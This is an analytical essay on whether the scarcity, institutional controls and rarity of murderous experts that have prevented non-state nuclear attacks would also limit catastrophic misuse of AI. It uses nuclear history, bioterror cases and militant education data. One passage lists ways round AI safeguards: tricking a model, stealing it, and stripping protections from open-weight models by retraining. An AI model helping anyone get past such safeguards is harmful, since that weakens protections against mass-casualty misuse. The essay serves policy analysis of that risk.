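# Whether the restraints that have prevented nuclear attacks by non-state actors would also restrain the misuse of AI

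## The question and its terms

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and nine states hold them today. Non-state groups have also wanted them, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the jihadist network al-Qaeda, but no public evidence shows that any such group ever had one. *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (Lennon, 2026), a UN News article, reports no nuclear terrorist attack in the roughly 80 years since the technology appeared. An older Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities*, cites experts who say that no terrorist group has ever built a bomb. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by Congress, reports no known case of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon, finished or home-made, in the fifteen years after 2008.

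Some people find this record reassuring about artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that few people have both the desire and the means to kill on a vast scale. If that has been true for eighty years with the most destructive weapon ever built, they argue, it should remain true as AI makes more expertise available to everyone.

The inference rests on two claims. The first is that few people both want to cause mass death and are able to. The second is that whatever has kept motive and capability apart in the nuclear case will also keep them apart with AI. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. If the shortage of bomb-grade uranium is nearly the whole reason that no non-state actor has carried out a nuclear attack, then eighty years without one are poor evidence about a weapon that needs no uranium, however rare murderous experts may be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*,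 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that it is deeply unclear whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

Specialists in nuclear security do not consider the record inevitable either. The National Academies write that it is "no accident" and credit deterrence, arms control, counterterrorism and decades of spending, though their committee did not foresee an imminent attack. Mauro Miedico, who directs the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, told Lennon that the mechanisms now in place are part of the explanation, but that the threat has never been as high as it is today. He was referring to groups that recruit AI specialists and fly drones. However, the attack he described was a "dirty bomb" carried by a drone, which would be far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

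### Who, why, with what, and how often

A *non-state actor* is a person or group that acts without a government's authority, such as a terrorist organisation, a cult or an individual. The boundary between state and non-state actors is not sharp. The National Academies describe a continuum along which governments fund and arm groups that they only partly control, and they cite the Islamic State, which tried to hold territory and perform most of the functions of a state. Under the definition used here, a state-sponsored militia is a non-state actor only when it acts outside its sponsor's control. This distinction matters for nuclear attacks because states control almost all of the weapons, material and expertise. According to the National Academies, a terrorist group would need either a state's complicity or a state's failure.

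*Motive* is a wish to cause a given harm that is strong enough to act on. The harm has to be specified because a group may want to frighten a city without wanting to destroy it. In November 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a package of explosives and radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. According to the National Academies, he said he wanted to demonstrate that Chechen rebels could carry out such an attack. He had the material and gave away its location, so his motive was not to kill as many people as possible.

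*Capability* is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and help needed to carry out an attack. Other writers divide the subject differently. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers, looks at motive, capability and opportunity. The National Academies require access, capability and motivation, with access covering the weapon or the material, a safe place to work and enough time. Because the definition used here includes materials, a person could learn much of what a weapons physicist knows from an AI and still be incapable of a nuclear attack for lack of plutonium.

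*Propensity* is the share of people able to carry out a given attack who try to do so in a year. Multiplying it by the number of able people gives the expected number of attempts per year. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people could mount an attack and propensity is one in 100,000, the expected number is one attempt a century. With ten million able people and the same propensity, it is a hundred attempts a year. But propensity may well change as the pool grows, because people who acquire an ability through a decade of training could differ in temperament from people who acquire it in an afternoon. Much of the disagreement about AI is about the direction and size of that change.

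### What counts as a nuclear attack

The UN's definition of "nuclear terrorism", which the National Academies adopt, includes any unlawful use of radioactive material intended to kill, injure, cause serious damage or coerce. It covers three quite different kinds of event.

A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction in *fissile material*, which for this purpose means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A group could try to steal a finished weapon or build an *improvised nuclear device*, a crude explosive made from stolen or bought fissile material. Such a device would be unreliable and its yield hard to predict, but the National Academies estimate that one detonated in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

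A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives or other means to scatter radioactive material, of the kind that hospitals and industry use, over perhaps several city blocks. It involves no chain reaction, and the danger to life is far lower than from a nuclear explosion. Most of the damage would come from fear and the cost of the clean-up. The materials are also easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon, which is why the National Academies consider a dirty bomb the more likely choice for terrorists.

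Sabotage of a nuclear facility aims to damage it and perhaps release radiation, and people have repeatedly tried it. In August 2014 an insider, whom investigators never identified, sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The reactor shut down and no radioactive material escaped. The National Academies cite a University of Maryland count of more than 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963, most apparently by malicious actors rather than protesters. In May 2026 drones attacked the only nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. The Jerusalem Post attributed the attack to Iran or one of its proxies, which illustrates how hard it can be to distinguish state from non-state actors.

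Non-state actors have a record free of nuclear attacks only if we count nuclear explosions alone, and people argue about AI from that narrower record. Lennon's statement that there has never been a nuclear terrorist attack is true in this sense. But the same article includes strikes on nuclear power plants among its examples of nuclear terrorism, and on that wider definition the statement is hard to reconcile with the Maryland count. The difference between the two records may point to a cause, since attackers have reached reactors and Chechen rebels obtained caesium, but no group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb.

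### Four kinds of restraint

People who credit "social dynamics" with the absence of nuclear attacks can mean physical scarcity, control by institutions, the need for other people's help, the attacker's own reasons not to act, or several of these at once. Some of these are hardly social, and it helps to separate them because AI could weaken one without weakening another.

Scarcity is the plainest of these restraints. The National Academies call fissile material the most significant barrier to an improvised nuclear device, ahead of expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had already judged in 1977 that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if somebody supplied the material. This restraint does not depend on people's motives, because even someone intent on mass murder cannot build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium.

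Scarcity depends partly on institutions, because governments decide how much of the material exists and who can get near it. Under one programme, the United States and Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Nuclear plants use guards, alarms and rules that require two or three people to be present for critical work. Police and intelligence services look for plots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways such institutions prevent severe harm. They can make an attack impossible, as when police intercept it, or unappealing, as the threat of prison does for most people.

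Controls also need upkeep. Some 66 countries have still not joined the UN convention against nuclear terrorism, which Miedico attributes to a lack of technical capacity. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to secure nuclear materials, Roecker judges in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. If institutions have done much of the restraining, the absence of attacks reflects work that governments could stop doing.

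Needing other people's help also restrains an attacker, because any of them can refuse, bungle the work or go to the police. A nuclear project would need metallurgists, engineers, chemists and physicists, as well as people to move and hide the material and probably an insider to supply it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that advanced terrorist operations rely on trust, coordination and real-world experience, and that AI does not replace these. In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues expect a bad actor to depend less on other people as machines automate more actions. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the brief covers the coming years and the tools terrorists are likely to adopt, while Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults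 across a wide range of non-physical work.

Attackers also have their own reasons for restraint, which are of two easily confused kinds. The first is a reason not to want mass death. Most terrorist groups want political results and have supporters whom they do not want to harm or repel. The Israeli security analyst Chuck Freilich told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas and Hezbollah would be unlikely to cause a nuclear incident because of its effect on the Palestinian and Lebanese populations. The second is a preference for dependable weapons. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, by CSIS's figures, and a failed experiment wastes a group's money and time and damages its reputation. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the counterterrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point, also published the argument that terrorists have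 historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Groups that avoid exotic weapons for this reason do not object to mass killing as such, and they might adopt a deadlier method if it became cheap and reliable.

Neither kind of reason restrains everyone. CSIS sees the bigger danger in cults and nihilistic individuals who want to kill people or end the world and have no supporters to lose. The National Academies add groups that try to provoke retaliation because they hope to start a wider war or fulfil a prophecy.

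### AI systems in late 2026

The AI systems at issue are general models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, code and images, and which can then answer questions and follow instructions in almost any field. The best of them give expert-level help. CSIS cites recent assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained specialists at narrow scientific tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Given access to a computer, they can also carry out long tasks, such as writing, running and correcting software for hours with little supervision. Companies that offer these models add *safeguards*, measures that stop a system from helping with harmful requests. They train models to refuse, run filters that look for dangerous conversations, and can limit the most hazardous abilities to vetted users.

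Ways around the safeguards include tricking a model into answering, stealing it, and using an *open-weight model*, according to *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and users can often remove their safeguards with further training. According to CSIS, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted 368,944 text-generating models on 26 May 2026. Many of these are small models or altered copies of others, so the figure is better evidence that models are easy to get than that they are capable.

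*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. It excludes accidents, as well as harm that an AI system causes against the wishes of both its developers and its users. Nuclear weapons are not the main worry here. Roecker thinks that AI could speed up the learning an adversary needs for an improvised device, but the adversary would still have to find the fissile material. Shah and colleagues consider AI's help with biological weapons a more significant danger than its help with nuclear, chemical and radiological ones. They argue that in biology the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender, contagion can spread the harm, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They add that the size of the biological risk that AI contributes remains very uncertain.

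## The argument that hostile motive and great capability rarely meet

The reassuring view of AI misuse rests on a general claim about people who want to kill on a vast scale, whatever weapon they might use. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing on a vast scale takes both motive and capability.
2. Few people have the capability.
3. Few people have the motive.
4. Capable people are no more likely than others to have the motive, and may well be less likely.
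5. Very few people therefore have both.

The first premise is close to true by definition, provided that motive and capability can come from different members of a group as well as from one person. A leader who wants mass death can look for followers with scientific training, and Aum Shinrikyo had some. Counting only individuals who have both traits will therefore understate the danger from organisations.

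The fourth premise combines a weaker claim, that people able to make a weapon are as likely as anyone else to want to use it, with a stronger one, that they are less likely to. When both traits are rare, the weaker claim is enough for the conclusion. A strong positive correlation between the traits would undermine the argument.

Few people have the capability, but that depends on the state of technology, which changes. Someone can accept that all four premises held for the past eighty years and still expect the conclusion to fail in the next ten. Amodei takes roughly this position, using the same reasoning as the optimists to explain why he is worried.

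### From Joy to Amodei

The worry that capability will spread is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay for the magazine Wired, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that building a nuclear weapon had required highly protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. He expected genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to be different, because they would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and expected organisms and machines that copy themselves to multiply the damage.

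Joy wrote mostly about capability and said little about who the extreme individuals would be. He does recall Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. Although fictional, the example illustrates a weakness in the idea that skilled people are safe. The biologist acquires his skill before his motive, so his long training does nothing to filter him out.

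Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that societies should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. At least one of his predictions was too early. He thought engineers would quite likely make the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, within twenty years, but nobody has yet built the general-purpose machine he had in mind.

Amodei quotes Joy's essay at length in his own January 2026 essay, though he finds Joy too pessimistic and rejects relinquishment. He adds that great capability and hostile motive rarely occur in the same person. A person able to release a plague, he argues, probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need "pure malice, intense grievance, or instability" to want to kill huge numbers of people for no personal benefit. A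 disturbed loner may well have the malice, and can carry out a school shooting, but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

On this view, AI is dangerous because it would give the loner the scientist's ability without the scientist's temperament. Amodei writes that this will "break the correlation between ability and motive". He is more cautious about whether the correlation exists, saying only that the two "may even be" negatively correlated. He supports the idea by describing a typical specialist, but offers no data on how often specialists want to kill.

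### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how much depends on the correlation. Take 100 million adults. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of them could carry out a given attack and that 1 in a million has the motive, which makes 10,000 capable people and 100 motivated ones. The expected number of people with both traits is:

population × share who are capable × share of the capable who have the motive

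If the traits are independent, 1 in a million capable people has the motive, the same share as among everyone else, and the expected number of people with both is 0.01. A hundred populations of this size would contain one such person on average. If the motive is ten times rarer among the capable, the expected number drops to 0.001.

Now suppose that AI makes 1 in 10 adults capable, regardless of their motives. Ten million people are then capable, and since they were not selected for good character, 1 in a million of them has the motive. The expected number of people with both the capability and the motive is 10.

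| Situation | Capable people | Share of them with the motive | Expected number with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, traits independent | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Before AI, motive ten times rarer among the capable | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| After AI, motive still ten times rarer among the capable | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| After AI, correlation gone | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

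The rise from 0.001 to 10 is a factor of 10,000, made up of a factor of 1,000 from the larger number of capable people and a factor of 10 from the lost correlation. Amodei introduces the broken correlation with the word "Crucially", but here the increase in numbers matters a hundred times as much. The two would matter equally only if the motive had been a thousand times rarer among specialists than among everyone else, and a good salary and a stable personality probably don't make that much difference.

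The final figure is also 10 whatever the correlation was before AI. A strong negative correlation would mean that the world before AI was safer than we would estimate from the raw numbers, but it would offer no protection once capability no longer depended on the training and temperament that produced the correlation. Evidence about murderous experts is therefore more useful for interpreting the past than for forecasting. AI also cannot produce more than 100 people with both traits unless the motive spreads, because only 100 people in this population have it.

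The answer depends heavily on the assumption that AI helps people regardless of motive. If it mostly helps those who already have some training, part of the old correlation survives and the answer is closer to 1 than to 10. Some evidence suggests the change would begin this way. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through making a biological weapon. Science graduates are a much larger group than virologists, but many of them also have careers to protect. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, also worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. In the article's example, a disgruntled virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed than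 an untrained person who wants to cause harm.

The assumption could also fail in the other direction, because someone who wants to kill has more reason than the average person to spend months learning from an AI how to do it. If half of the motivated people succeeded, the expected number with both motive and capability would be 50, even if hardly anyone else learned.

### How few such people are known

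The best evidence for the argument is that there are so few exceptions. Amodei points out that highly skilled killers become huge news stories because they are so unusual. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and far more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, said that most people are busy and do not want to commit terrorism.

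This supports the premise that few people have the motive, but it is much weaker evidence that motive and capability are negatively correlated. In the worked example, the expected number of dangerous experts is 0.01 if the traits are independent and 0.001 if they are negatively correlated, so an observer would almost certainly find nobody in either case. Most biology graduates also lack some of what an attack would take, so the number of doctorates overstates how many capable people have held back. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few, she says, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

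### Kaczynski and the anthrax letters

One exception to the idea that ability comes with restraint is Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber. Over 17 years he killed three people with bombs and wounded many others out of hostility to modern technology. The FBI caught him only after two newspapers printed his manifesto under threat of further violence and his brother recognised the writing. One of the bombs gravely injured a friend of Joy, who later wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

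If Joy is right to call this luck, then training in molecular biology would not have kept Kaczynski from killing, and his skill and motive were closer to independent than to negatively correlated. But high intelligence does not make someone capable of a particular attack, and Kaczynski's training was in the wrong field for a plague. His case disproves the claim that gifted people do not murder, without showing that people able to kill millions would want to.

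The anthrax letters are a harder case for Amodei's argument. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them, acting alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years and was employed at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. Investigators considered him one of very few researchers in the country able to make the spores.

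Ivins resembled Amodei's typical specialist in having a long career and a position to lose. But in the government's account, his career was part of his motive. His vaccine programme was failing, scientists were criticising it, and he feared that it would end. After the attacks, the programme suddenly revived. Ivins also had serious psychological problems and, according to one of his therapists, a history of homicidal threats going back to graduate school, so he fits Amodei's description of the rare exceptions as well. His long employment shows that such a person can keep access to dangerous material through years of specialist work.

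No court tested this account, because Ivins took a fatal overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the sender posted the letters, doubted the evidence would stand up in court. In 2011 the National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, found that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It considered the link to a flask in Ivins's care weaker than the government had claimed, but took no view on his guilt. The FBI and the US Department of Justice stood by their conclusion.

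If Ivins was innocent, someone else had both the material and the will to send it. That person may have been another specialist, or someone less skilled than the investigators assumed, since the National Research Council could reach no significant conclusion about how much skill the work required. Either way, the case is a problem for the argument that hostile motive and great capability rarely meet.

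It is hard to say how awkward this case is for the argument. If 1,000 Americans had the necessary skill in 2001, one attacker among them would be a rate of 1 in 1,000, far above the 1 in a million in the worked example. But a rate based on one event is nearly worthless, and choosing the group after the crime exaggerates the rate. The harm was also much smaller than the kind the argument concerns. If the government is right about his motive, Ivins needed an attack that caused alarm but not a high death toll. The two letters recovered from news organisations even included advice to take penicillin, although the later letters to the senators included a death threat instead.

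### Engineers among violent Islamists

Samples of militants can give some idea of whether hostile motive and capability are correlated, which individual cases cannot establish. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities, and found educational information for 284 of them. Of these, 196 (69 per cent) had at least started higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12 per cent in the Arab world in the 1980s.

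Gambetta and Hertog could identify what 178 of the violent Islamists in their sample had studied, and 78 of those, or 44 per cent, had studied engineering. In the countries for which they had figures, weighted to match the sample, engineers made up 18 per cent of male students. They conclude that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as expected from their share of students. Engineers are overrepresented even if nobody with a missing record was an engineer, since they would still make up 19 per cent of the whole sample, several times their share of the male workforce.

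They also collected the names of 265 Islamist extremists connected with 36 attacks or plots in Western countries. Far fewer of them seem to have gone to university, but of the 22 whose subject was known, 13 were engineers.

Amodei has a reply to this kind of evidence, although he does not mention these figures. If an attack takes considerable ability, the people who succeed at it will be capable, even if capable people are less likely to want to attack. This is sound for people who carry out difficult attacks, but it fits the engineers poorly, because the first sample consists of members of groups, whatever they did there, and the second includes many people whom the authorities caught before they could act.

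Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence for the alternative explanation that groups chose recruits for their technical skill. Personal trust seemed to matter more in forming al-Qaeda cells, a few specialists usually made the bombs, and many engineers in Hamas held senior posts with no technical function. However, they also quote a British intelligence dossier that describes recruiters on university campuses looking for people with technical qualifications. They take this to mean that recruiters value the temperament of engineers, but recruiters might simply have wanted their skills.

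Gambetta and Hertog themselves point to frustrated ambition and a preference for order over ambiguity. Engineering was a prestigious and selective degree in much of the Middle East, but from the 1970s failing economies left many graduates without the careers they had expected. The preference for order would help explain why Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing groups outside the Muslim world. They defend the same contrast between left-wing and Islamist extremism in their later book, *Engineers of jihad*. Crace (2017), in a review also titled *Engineers of Jihad*, objects that they put too much weight on one correlation and treat religion as little more than context.

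Saudi Arabia provides a partial test of Amodei's view that people with a promising career have too much to lose. Saudi engineers had much better job prospects than engineers elsewhere in the region, and among 20 Saudi militants whose field of higher education was known, only two were engineers. The sample is small, but it supports his view. It also shows that the restraint comes from the career, not the skill. Trained people whose prospects collapse keep their skills and may acquire a grievance. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he is right, the restraint could weaken among people who already have the relevant training.

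The study is consistent with the premise that few people have the motive, because violent militants are a minuscule share of all engineers. An engineering degree also does not enable anyone to make a plague. If the motive were three times as common among capable people as among others, the starting figure in the worked example would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, still far below one person. But the study does undermine the general claim that educated people are too comfortable to join in mass violence. Three of the four pilots in the attacks of 11 September 2001 were engineers.

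### Malice and the choice of weapon

Someone who wants to kill many people does not necessarily want to use a particular weapon. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone white man in his mid-thirties without special expertise, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he had the chance. He might not, because a gun lets him choose his victims, see the result, and attack on the day he decides to act.

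Imitation also seems to matter. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common in the following decades as serial killing declined. He knows of no technological change that would explain the shift, and thinks murderers were copying each other. If only 1 in 100 of the motivated people in the worked example would consider a biological weapon, the expected number after AI falls from 10 to 0.1. Amodei calls this gap between what bad actors could do and what they would do the best objection to his argument.

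However, the choice of weapon may itself depend on skill. People seldom make serious plans to use a weapon they have no hope of making. If Ivins was guilty, he chose the weapon he had worked with for decades. Almost everything known about the preferences of unskilled killers comes from people who could not make a biological weapon, so their lack of interest in one is weak evidence about what they would do if they could. Amodei predicts that many people with the motive but not the ability would attempt biological attacks if they gained the ability, as they already attempt crimes that need little skill.

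If that is correct, few people have the motive partly because few people have the capability. In the worked example, the number of people with the motive would rise above 100 when AI made ten million people capable, because some who had never considered the weapon would begin to. One widely reported success could then raise the number further by giving later killers something to copy.

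## Why non-state actors have not been able to get a nuclear weapon

Since governments own nearly all nuclear weapons and fissile material, a non-state actor has only three ways to get a weapon. It could steal one, receive one from a government, or obtain fissile material and build an improvised nuclear device. Each route has different obstacles, and the evidence that these obstacles work is stronger for some than for others.

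### Stealing a finished weapon

The nine nuclear-armed states keep their roughly 12,000 warheads in guarded bunkers, in missile silos and aboard submarines, and there is no public evidence that anyone has ever stolen one. Many warheads also have permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Guards matter more than these locks, because a thief who could never set off the warhead would still have its uranium or plutonium.

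Governments have lost nuclear weapons by accident. The National Academies count six American weapons or components that went missing before 1968 and have not been recovered, and the Soviet Union may have lost more. Most of the American ones are under the sea, where a terrorist group would be unlikely to find them. Theft with inside help is a more realistic danger. The National Academies warn that far-right American groups are recruiting military personnel, which could make nuclear weapons less secure.

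### Receiving one from a government

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many American officials feared that a hostile government would secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that this would make sense only for a leader who expected to stay anonymous, because a leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly. Lieber and Press therefore examined how often investigators identify the people behind a terrorist attack.

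No non-state actor has carried out a nuclear attack, so the evidence on whether investigators could trace one comes from conventional attacks. Investigators traced about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 people or more to the group responsible. They traced 36 of the 37 attacks (97 per cent) that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major allied country. The more people an attack killed, the more likely investigators were to identify the group, presumably because governments searched harder.

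These figures measure how often investigators identified the group, not its sponsor. Lieber and Press rely on reasoning to get from the group to the sponsor. They argue that a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and that outsiders usually know about such relationships. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. In their 2013 Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they name Pakistan as the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Iran has since produced a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which arguably adds it to the list, but the list is still short.

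A reader of their article raised the harder problem that parts of a government can act without its leaders. The reader suspected that part of Pakistan's security apparatus had sheltered Osama bin Laden, and the country as a whole had suffered little for it. A government that gave terrorists a bomb might likewise hope to escape punishment by blaming a rogue officer. Press replied that no leader cautious enough to avoid a direct nuclear strike would stake his country on his enemies believing that story. He accepted, however, that a rogue commander could get a bomb if a government collapsed, and said that their study had not assessed this danger. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) makes the wider point that nuclear terrorism remains a threat even if governments are unlikely to hand over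 a bomb.

The argument is persuasive for deliberate transfers by a government in control of its weapons. It depends on leaders believing they would be caught, so Lieber and Press criticise American officials for publicly lamenting the gaps in nuclear forensics, the tracing of a bomb's material to its source. Ordinary intelligence work, such as intercepted calls and tips from allies, solved most past cases. The restraint depends entirely on the motives of governments, so it would work just as well if thousands of terrorist groups were asking for a bomb.

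### Making the material

A group that can neither steal a weapon nor find a donor needs fissile material to build one. Natural uranium will not work in a bomb. Someone must either enrich it, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or use it in a reactor to make plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically (reprocessing). Either method requires an industrial plant.

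In the 1960s, American weapons scientists estimated what it would cost an imaginary small country to produce plutonium for a handful of bombs a year. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would take several hundred staff and $10 million a year. A rich cult might conceivably raise the money, but it would have much more trouble hiding a reactor and its workforce for years from a government with strong reasons to shut them down.

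Even states struggle to protect enrichment plants. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment capacity in 12 days in June 2025. However, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, still does not know the exact location of a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. A determined government can apparently hide an enrichment plant, but it has territory, an army and tunnels to help it do so.

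Fissile material is a *chokepoint*, an input that every attacker needs and that a few parties can watch or withhold. Only states have produced it, and only about two dozen countries hold a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material. The knowledge of how a bomb works has no comparable chokepoint.

### What three physicists worked out for themselves

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began testing how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon without classified information. It assigned the work to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, neither of whom had worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb.

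According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified papers, the physicists could read anything unclassified and use computers and other unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid all secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Their goal was a "credible" design with a yield large enough to matter militarily.

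They finished in about three years, working part-time. They chose the more difficult of the two basic designs, partly because they found it more interesting. In April 1967 they submitted their design for a hypothetical test, in which the laboratory's experts calculated what it would do. A State Department announcement later that year described the result as a workable design. The experiment became well known after 2003 as proof that there were no secrets left about the bomb.

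Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that the experiment proves so much. The government has blacked out the technical verdict, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, notes that what remains legible is mostly critical. The laboratory's reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and thought they had no good reason to be so confident in the expected yield. When Wellerstein wrote, the best evidence of success was that Dobson remembered James Frank, a senior designer, saying the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

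The papers released in 2025 somewhat strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. In one of them, an introduction to a classified briefing, Frank said it had succeeded using only unclassified sources. The details remain secret, so outsiders cannot check what counted as success. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The physicists also built nothing, and they assumed that their imaginary country would supply the plutonium, the explosives and the workshops.

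### Skill that documents do not convey

A design on paper omits much of what weapon makers know. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how the weapons had spread and what their designers recalled. They concluded that *tacit knowledge*, practical skill learned by doing that written instructions do not fully convey, is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argue that if every designer retired without training a successor, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them instead of copying them from documents.

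Frank made a similar point to his audiences in the 1960s. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on. The experiment and the sociologists contradict each other less than they seem to, because Livermore tested whether capable people could work out a design from published physics, while MacKenzie and Spinardi studied what it takes to turn a design into a weapon that its makers trust.

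It is hard to say how much a lack of tacit knowledge has held anyone back, because the countries that lacked it usually lacked fissile material as well. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the first Soviet test came only in August 1949. Some of that delay came from having to learn new skills, but Soviet engineers also had to find uranium and build a reactor before they had any plutonium.

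A terrorist group might also accept a less reliable bomb than a state would. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb is being confident that it will work as expected, which the superpowers achieved through a long series of tests. A state needs that confidence to deter its neighbours, but a group that wants to kill people might not, since even an explosion far smaller than the one at Hiroshima could kill a great many people in a city. Tacit knowledge is still a real obstacle for such a group, which would have few experts and probably no chance to test. It could recruit people with the right experience, but even they could not build a bomb without fissile material.

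### How much material has leaked

Since 1993 the IAEA has collected reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. By the end of 2025 its Incident and Trafficking Database contained 4,626 incidents, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of them have little to do with bombs. Only 359, nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 per cent probably did not, and in the remaining 24 per cent the intent was unclear. Nuclear material of any kind, including natural uranium, was involved in 14 per cent of all incidents. The rest mostly involved items such as lost industrial and medical sources or contaminated scrap metal.

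Cases involving material that could be used in a weapon are much rarer. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 290 trafficking or malicious cases up to that year, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Police usually seized grams. They seized kilograms in a few cases, most recently in 1994, when Czech police found about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. The IAEA's inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough to make a bomb.

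Seizure records cover only the material that police found, and the IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. Its database also relies on voluntary reports from 145 states. A small seizure may also be a sample from a larger stock. In 2006, Georgian officers posing as buyers arrested a Russian smuggler with less than 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. He claimed he could supply kilograms more, but nobody has found any.

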